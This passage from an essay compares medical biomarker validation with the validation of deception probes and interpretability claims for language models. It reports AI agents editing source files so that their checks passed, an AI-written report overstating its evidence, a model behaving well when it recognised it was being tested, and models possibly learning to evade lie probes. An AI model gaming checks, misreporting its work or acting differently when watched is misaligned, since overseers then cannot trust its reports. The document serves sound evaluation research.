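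Regulatory qualification is a judgement on the marker itself. In the United States, a developer seeking qualification for one context of use sends the Food and Drug Administration a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence. If the agency qualifies the marker, any drug company can rely on it in that context without proving its validity again.

The guidelines seem to have improved reporting modestly. Daniël Korevaar and colleagues found that diagnostic studies in 12 leading journals reported about 12 of STARD's original 25 items in 2000 and about 15 in 2012. Peggy Sekula and colleagues found only a slight improvement after REMARK, and papers that cited the guideline were hardly better than those that did not. Rules about sharing data have also fallen short. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers published in *Nature Genetics* when the journal required authors to deposit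 their raw data. Outsiders could not have reproduced the results of 10 of these papers, even in principle.

Fixing the analysis in advance may have a larger effect. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, after registration had become standard. Registration could explain the fall because it makes it harder to pick a favourable outcome afterwards, but treatments and trial methods were also changing.

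### A protocol for a deception probe

Suppose a company claims that "this probe detects deception". Its customer-service assistant writes 100,000 replies a day, and its reviewers have time to read about 500 mistaken flags. The false-positive rate therefore has to stay below 0.5%. Before the test, the company might fix the following:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Flagging replies by one version of the assistant, in English, for human review |
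| Deceptive reply | A reply that misreports what the assistant did, when the record of its actions was in its context |
| Measurement | Layer 30, highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens |
| Decision rule | One saved set of weights, and a threshold of 0.82 |
| Requirements | Sensitivity above 70% and a false-positive rate below 0.5% |
| Sample | 200 deceptive and 1,549 honest replies, all written after the lock |
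| Blinding | Reviewers label replies without seeing scores, and the probe team does not see the labels |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, once every reply has a label and a score |

Before this point, the company would run its null controls and correct for having searched through layers. A probe that passed would support a narrower claim than the original, because misreporting an action is only one kind of deception.

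Pepe combines the two requirements in a single null hypothesis, which here is that the sensitivity is 70% or less or the false-positive rate is 0.5% or more. The probe passes only if the data reject both possibilities, so a probe that flags everything fails despite its perfect sensitivity. A bad probe fails to meet at least one requirement, and it can pass overall only if the test of that requirement gives the wrong result. The company can therefore test each requirement at the usual 5% level and keep the overall chance of a wrong pass within 5%.

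### How many replies does the test need?

If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent honest replies is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 0.5% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when f is 0.005:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6

So 598 honest replies without a false alarm are enough. To support a rate below 0.01%, the company would need 29,956. The number needed is approximately 3 / f.

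A test that allows no false alarms will often reject a good probe. If the true rate is 0.1%, five times better than required, the probe still has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 598 replies. A larger sample lets the company tolerate a few:

| False alarms allowed | Honest replies needed | Chance that a probe with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
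| 3 | 1,549 | 93% |

If a probe catches at least 152 of 200 deceptive replies, we can say with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 70%. A probe with a true sensitivity of 80% has about a 93% chance of catching that many. Its chance of passing both parts is then about 86%.

The company has to choose one row of the table in advance. Suppose it instead passes the probe if there are no false alarms in 598 replies, continues to 947 replies and allows one if that fails, and then continues to 1,549 and allows three if that fails too. Each rule alone has a 5% chance of passing a probe whose true false-alarm rate is exactly 0.5%, but together they pass it about 10% of the time. E-values would avoid this problem, provided the company plans to use them from the start.

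These numbers also assume that the replies are independent. If 1,549 replies were built from 30 templates, they would provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent replies. Finding deceptive replies is harder still. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, reviewers would have to label about 200,000 random replies to find 200. Instructed lies would be much easier to collect, but Cooney and colleagues' results on trained lies show that instructed lies can badly misrepresent the cases that matter. The company also can't save effort by labelling only the replies that the probe flags, because that would leave out the deceptive replies it misses.

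If the probe fails, the company can retrain it but will need a new test sample. If the company updates the assistant, the old result no longer applies to the new version.

### A sealed test in practice

A locked test can be cheap when the data are artificial. For the first maze experiment, Sion trained the probes on one set of 4,800 mazes, froze 16 predictors, including the baselines, and opened a second set of 4,800 only once. Recording the second set's activations cost about $0.75 in cloud computing, and the final analysis took 30 seconds.

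Sion also set conditions for abandoning the work. The language model had to solve at least 70% of the easier mazes, since a failure to decode unchosen paths would mean little if the model could not do the task. The first model solved 9 of 16, so Sion replaced it. The final test would count as insufficient if it had fewer than 180 usable pairs of mazes or 100 families of related mazes.

The probe had already done badly during development, getting 3.0% of pairs right, compared with 15.6% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. Sion could have tried another layer or kind of probe, but tested the frozen version anyway and reported that it failed. Sion reports the later experiments separately, so readers can tell which result came from the original plan. The seal was weak because it relied on authorisation and an access log, which Sion acknowledges would not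 have stopped an administrator from looking. An outside custodian would make a favourable result more convincing.

### Does the wording match the method?

Two audits in 2026 examined how interpretability researchers present their evidence. One, a pilot study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, graded 186 claims from 50 papers on Pearl's causal ladder, once for the method and once for the wording. A linear probe counts as association and an ablation as intervention. Words such as "encodes" and "computes" count as the highest grade, counterfactual.

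Of the 185 claims with valid grades, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44–63%) had wording that readers could take as stronger than the method supports. In 76, the gap was one rung, typically because researchers patched some components and then called them "the circuit". In the other 23, it was two rungs, as when researchers treated a successful probe as evidence that the model "encodes" something. Such wording was as common in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain it. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuits and 35% in applied papers.

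Language models did the grading, which adds uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main grades with human oversight, and a check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus, then graded the claims from fixed instructions. Their agreement on wording was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Opus found a gap in only 41.9% of claims in this second round.

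Much depends on what "encodes" means. Many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can decode the property. The study counts it as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. When the researchers removed 12 gaps that rested only on conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47.0%. They also warn that the figures measure how readers might misunderstand a claim, not whether the underlying results are reliable.

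The checklist is still useful. Authors use it to record what they measured, which rung their method reaches and which rung their claim needs. They then list the explanations they have not ruled out, the robustness tests they ran, and the models and tasks their claim covers.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

An identification assumption is something that must be true for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, researchers who patch a direction usually assume that the patch has not switched on a normally inactive pathway, as it did in the example of French and German text. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that a score such as faithfulness cannot replace a statement of these assumptions. They propose five steps for authors:

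1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what follows if the assumptions fail.

None of the ten papers in the first audit had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three more did so in part. One person chose and graded these papers, so the counts do not estimate how common the practice is.

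A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but it adds little evidence because its two graders saw only the title, abstract and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract rarely shows whether the paper has one. The graders also agreed poorly on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The argument for disclosure does not depend on these counts, since readers cannot judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

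Lan and colleagues focus more on what happens after publication. Replications, failed attempts and criticisms often end up in forum posts or private messages, where other researchers may never see them. They propose a shared platform that would link this material to the original claims, allow revisions at any time, and gradually turn the most useful checks into guidelines. They cite MIAME and GRADE as precedents but have not tested whether such a platform would attract enough contributors or improve the research.

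### AI agents that re-run studies

Few reviewers have time to run a paper's code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that runs it for them. The agents also check whether a project's conclusions match its evidence, repeat the experiments, and test whether the findings extend to new data or another model. Bai and colleagues tried the system on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten exploring open questions. The other ten were human-written repositories.

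More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. The checks also covered matters such as redundant code, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that a finding was wrong. But some failures were serious. One AI-written report said its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another project gave a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it came from only the first 20 examples. The correlation across the full dataset was 0.72. One human-written repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in the paper.

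Human judges applied the same checklist and found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these and another 51 that the judges had missed. Agreement with the judges was above 80% for the full system but averaged about 45% for versions that could not run the code. The judges spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. The system usually took less than half an hour on an AI-generated project and about an hour on a human-written repository.

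The comparison favours the system in some ways. One judge reviewed each project once, whereas the system ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. Repeated runs catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms. The judges were three of the paper's authors, who also rated the system's findings, so no independent reviewer confirmed the 51 extra findings. Testing the system on a mix of repositories with planted errors and repositories known to be sound would measure its sensitivity and false-positive rate. In early runs, the agents sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although they had been told not to. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter prompts, restricted file access and version control.

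In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems reproduce 16 existing papers to find out how reliably the systems carry out experiments. Human experts and a language model scored the results, and a failed replication counted against the AI system. In an audit, a failed replication has to count against the original paper instead, which is safe only if the AI system has already shown that it can reproduce results known to be correct.

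### Do checklists create a false sense of rigour?

Lan and colleagues warn that a study may gain "a false sense of rigor" by passing a checklist. The Duke papers, for example, could have passed a checklist requiring independent patients, cross-validation, available code and a plausible biological explanation. Duke's own reviewers seem to have relied on journals' acceptance of the work. Lin and Liu likewise acknowledge that authors might fill a section on assumptions with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for substantive assumptions and ways to test them.

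The objection is strongest against items that authors can satisfy with a sentence, such as a statement that they fixed the threshold in advance. It is harder to fake a dated file of the weights and threshold, deposited with a third party before the test data existed, or predictions submitted before the labels were released. Outsiders can check both, and a checklist could ask for either one instead of a statement. AI agents could then check at low cost whether the deposited code produces the reported numbers.

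Even a study that passes all these checks may answer an unimportant question or measure the wrong thing. Lan and colleagues therefore want guidelines to set minimum requirements and form part of a wider judgement. Strict rules could also slow exploratory work, in which researchers need to change layers, prompts and thresholds freely. The Institute of Medicine's lock applies once discovery ends, and interpretability researchers could likewise wait to lock a procedure until they want others to rely on it.

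## Where does the comparison with medicine break down?

Biomarker and interpretability researchers both search through many candidates, measure things indirectly and hope to act on the results. The case for borrowing medicine's safeguards is an argument from analogy that what has helped one field should help a similar one.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Some similarities are irrelevant to an analogy's conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), "has the same colour as" follows the same logic for swans as "has the same length as" does for line segments. Yet nobody would infer from swans of the same colour gathering in groups that lines of equal length do too. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore sets two conditions for a good analogy. The shared features must be clearly connected to the conclusion in the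 familiar field, and no critical difference in the new field may break that connection.

Medicine's safeguards work for different reasons, so it makes sense to test the analogy separately for each. Correcting for multiple tests applies to both fields, because a large search through noisy data produces some results by chance, whether the data come from blood or from activations. Randomised trials work by creating two similar groups, but a researcher who edits a network can run the same prompt with and without the edit, so part of the reason for randomising disappears.

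Even a good analogy may show only that an idea is worth testing. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal would also attract lightning. He wrote "Let the experiment be made" rather than treating the list as proof.

### What access to the network replaces

Researchers can copy a network, rerun it as often as they like, and change one activation while leaving the others alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents this as an advantage over other sciences and notes that several null controls need at most one forward pass. Medical researchers can't build a patient with scrambled biology as a control for a blood test.

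Some of these experiments have no medical counterpart. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction that represented awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A medical trial can hide which treatment patients are getting, but it can't make them forget that they are in a trial. Interpreting the 8% figure still requires assuming that the edit removed the model's awareness and did not cause misaligned behaviour in some other way.

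Access also helps with missed cases, because a developer, unlike doctors in a screening study, can investigate any case that tests negative.

A developer with access to a model's weights still needs varied data to build a representative set of prompts, and a trial with people to find out whether human reviewers will act on a probe's flags. Many outside researchers also lack access to the weights of the most capable models.

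Access to a model also doesn't settle which of two explanations is right when both fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that asking fewer questions can't help, because an explanation that answers a full set of questions also answers any subset of them. Researchers may not know in advance which new interventions would distinguish the two explanations.

### Should developers validate the probe or the recipe?

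The NHS-Galleri trial took about five years from its registration in 2021 to its main results in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, in November. At that rate, a five-year trial of a probe would span 12 generations of models.

Because each new network needs its own probe, developers could instead validate a fixed procedure for choosing the training data, the layer and the threshold. Each new model would then be one test of the procedure. Ten successes in ten models would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, because a procedure that fails that often still has about a 5% chance of succeeding on all ten. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% by the same standard would take 59 successes in a row. Both figures assume that the models are independent, which successive models from one company are not. A good record may justify a shorter check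 on the next model, but not skipping the check.

Drug companies have a similar problem when they run a trial with an early version of a test and then want to sell another version. *Practical Guidance for Implementing Predictive Biomarkers into Early Phase Clinical Studies* explains that they may need a bridging study, in which a laboratory re-analyses stored samples from the trial with the final test. It advises companies to avoid bridging if they can, but to store enough samples in case they need it.

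Tissue samples for validating a medical test can run short. *Pan-tumor validation of FoundationOne®CDx as a companion diagnostic for RET fusions* describes a bridging study for a test that identifies patients who may benefit from the cancer drug selpercatinib. Earlier tests had found the relevant genetic change in 243 trial patients, but only 119 had enough tissue left, and 87 of those samples gave a valid result. The new test agreed with the earlier ones on 79 of the 87 (90.8%, 95% confidence interval 82.9–95.3%) and on all 138 negative samples with valid results.

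A new test's agreement with an old test can differ from its accuracy. *Identifying fibroblast growth factor receptor genetic alterations using RNA‐based assays* reports that a new test found 82 of the 94 positives identified by the test used in the trial. In a separate comparison with a third method, the new test found 103 of 104 positives, so some of the disagreements in the first comparison may have been the old test's mistakes. *Multistakeholder scientific advice for medicinal products* reports a European focus group's warning that good analytical performance does not directly translate into good clinical performance.

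Bridging should be easier for probes that classify users' requests than for probes that detect the model's own lies. A developer can store the requests indefinitely, run all of them through the new model and compare the new probe's outputs with the old one's. Stored lies, however, were told by the old model, and reading them may produce different activations in the new model than lying does. The developer therefore needs new lies from the new model. A medical bridging study changes the test but keeps the patients' samples, whereas here the model, which corresponds to the patient, changes along with the probe.

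A threshold can also fail even if the test has not changed. Buntz (2025), in *Enhancing biomarker validation by defining what 'enough' looks like*, describes a blood test for Alzheimer's disease that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in May 2025. Researchers applied the cleared cut-offs to two groups:

| Patients and cut-offs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 101 people in a research study, cleared cut-offs | 99% | 85% |
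| 252 patients at a memory clinic, cleared cut-offs | 100% | 23% |
| The same 252 patients, in-house cut-offs | 96% | 79% |

The last row may be too favourable if researchers chose the in-house cut-offs using the same patients. Developers can reset a probe's threshold for false alarms fairly quickly, since a new model soon produces thousands of ordinary replies. Checking that the probe still catches lies takes much longer, because somebody has to find the lies first.

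### There is no biopsy for deception

A reference standard is the method used to decide which cases count as real, such as a biopsy for many cancers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

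One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be aiming to mislead her.

Role-play causes another difficulty. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the reply dishonest, although the model seems to have been writing fiction.

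Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini stop saying so. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false answers were not lies.

These problems matter less for claims that don't mention intent. Researchers can check a log to see whether an assistant ran the tests it says it ran, without knowing why it might misreport them. Medicine also has weak reference standards. *Biomarkers for early diagnosis of AKI in the ICU* explains that researchers judge new markers of kidney injury against creatinine, a substance in the blood that can look normal while the kidneys are failing. If a new marker is high and creatinine is normal, the marker may be wrong, or it may have detected an injury that creatinine missed.

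### How a poor reference distorts accuracy

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which 200 of 1,000 patients have typhoid. The reference test detects only 100 of them but gives no false positives. A new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%.

If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test flags 80 of the 100 cases that the reference found, so its measured sensitivity is correct. It also flags 80 of the 100 cases that the reference missed, which researchers will count as false alarms. With the 80 real false alarms, that makes 160 among the 900 patients who tested negative on the reference, so the measured specificity is 740/900, or 82.2%.

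The tests may instead tend to miss the same patients. If their results in people with typhoid have a correlation of 0.4, the new test detects 96 of the cases that the reference detected and only 64 of those that the reference missed. The last row of the table shows an extreme case where the new test detects exactly the same cases as the reference.

| Missed cases | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | True specificity | Measured specificity |
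|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 80% | 90% | 82.2% |
| Partly shared | 80% | 96% | 90% | 84.0% |
| Identical | 50% | 100% | 90% | 91.1% |

Something like the last row could happen if researchers label a model's replies by reading its written reasoning. Smith and colleagues point out that these labels count any deception that doesn't appear in the reasoning as harmless. If half of the deception doesn't appear there, a probe that detects only the other half will have a measured sensitivity of 100%.

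False positives in the reference labels lower a probe's measured sensitivity more when cases are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million replies are deceptive, and reviewers recognise all of them but also mislabel 1% of the honest replies. They would label 10,990 replies as deceptive. A perfect probe would flag only the 1,000 that are, so its measured sensitivity would be about 9%.

Combining several references can make this worse. In the typhoid example, adding a second reference test with some false positives lowered the new test's measured sensitivity from 80% to 52.5%. The paper still recommends that researchers adopt a standard combination.

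Statisticians can correct for a poor reference standard if they know its error rates. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two correction methods, both of which require the reference's sensitivity and specificity. Nobody knows these figures for labels of strategic deception. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* offers a correction for cases where both the test and the reference depend on experts' unreliable readings. It uses the level of agreement between experts, so researchers should have several people label the same replies, although this won't reveal a lie that every reviewer misses.

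Interpretability has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm which replies were really deceptive. This mainly weakens external validation and trials, because both depend on knowing that. It does not affect checks of whether an SAE finds the same latents when trained with another random seed.

### Training can change what a marker means

A model trained to score well on a lie probe may keep lying in ways the probe misses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. In medicine, a tumour can become resistant to a drug, but measuring PSA does not make it harder to detect.

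Choosing between models can have a similar effect without any training on the score. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a model that all lie equally often, and releases the one with the best score on a lie probe. If the scores differ only through normally distributed chance errors, the winner's score will be better than the average by about 1.9 standard deviations. Measuring the winner again on new replies would remove this advantage, but it would not help if the winner scored well because it tells a kind of lie the probe misses.

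Once developers have used a marker to train or select models, its earlier validation may no longer apply. They could keep a second marker out of training and selection and use it only for checking. This would be most useful if the two markers had different weaknesses, since training against one might otherwise make both unreliable.

### Is it too early for standards?

Besides slowing exploratory work, formal standards might soon become outdated if techniques change quickly. Lan and colleagues, who want only minimum requirements, reply that general methods such as activation patching and steering are likely to last, just as good programming practices have outlasted particular tools.

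The recent history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offers evidence both for and against setting standards early. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 studying SAEs and judged progress largely by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The team now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks. A standard written at the start of 2024 might have required reconstruction accuracy and entrenched the wrong measure. But a rule requiring researchers to compare each new method with a simple alternative would have exposed the problem sooner. Requirements for fair comparisons are likely to last longer than requirements for a particular score.

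A commenter on the team's post argues that researchers should not have to justify their work by its expected uses, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of theirs. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its proposed framework.

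The argument for setting standards now is that companies already act on interpretability findings. Anthropic used a steering direction in an audit of a model before release, and Google runs probes in public versions of Gemini. Calling such work exploratory would not reduce the harm if it were wrong.

Standards that rise with the stakes could meet both concerns. Buntz describes FDA guidance from January 2025 that asks for full validation when biomarker measurements will support decisions such as approving a drug or setting its dose. It leaves much more to companies' judgement when they use the measurements only for internal decisions. Some companies divide their work into three levels, which could have equivalents for feature claims:

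| Stakes | Practice for biomarkers | Possible practice for feature claims |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Measure the variation, state the limits and keep claims modest | Explore freely, but record how many things were tried |
| Medium, such as guiding a mid-stage trial | Validate the most important properties under controlled conditions | Before a claim guides an audit, repeat it on new data with null controls |
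| High, such as choosing patients' treatment | Set criteria in advance, test stability and control changes | Before a probe blocks replies or supports a release, run a locked test on the current model |

Matching validation to a finding's intended use fails if the finding moves to a more serious use without new evidence. Buntz recommends checking at each major stage whether a biomarker now supports more serious decisions than its original context of use described. A drug company can do this for its own biomarkers, but researchers who publish a latent as an exploratory finding can't control what others do with it. The company that relies on the latent would have to validate it further, and may be under pressure to treat the stakes as low.
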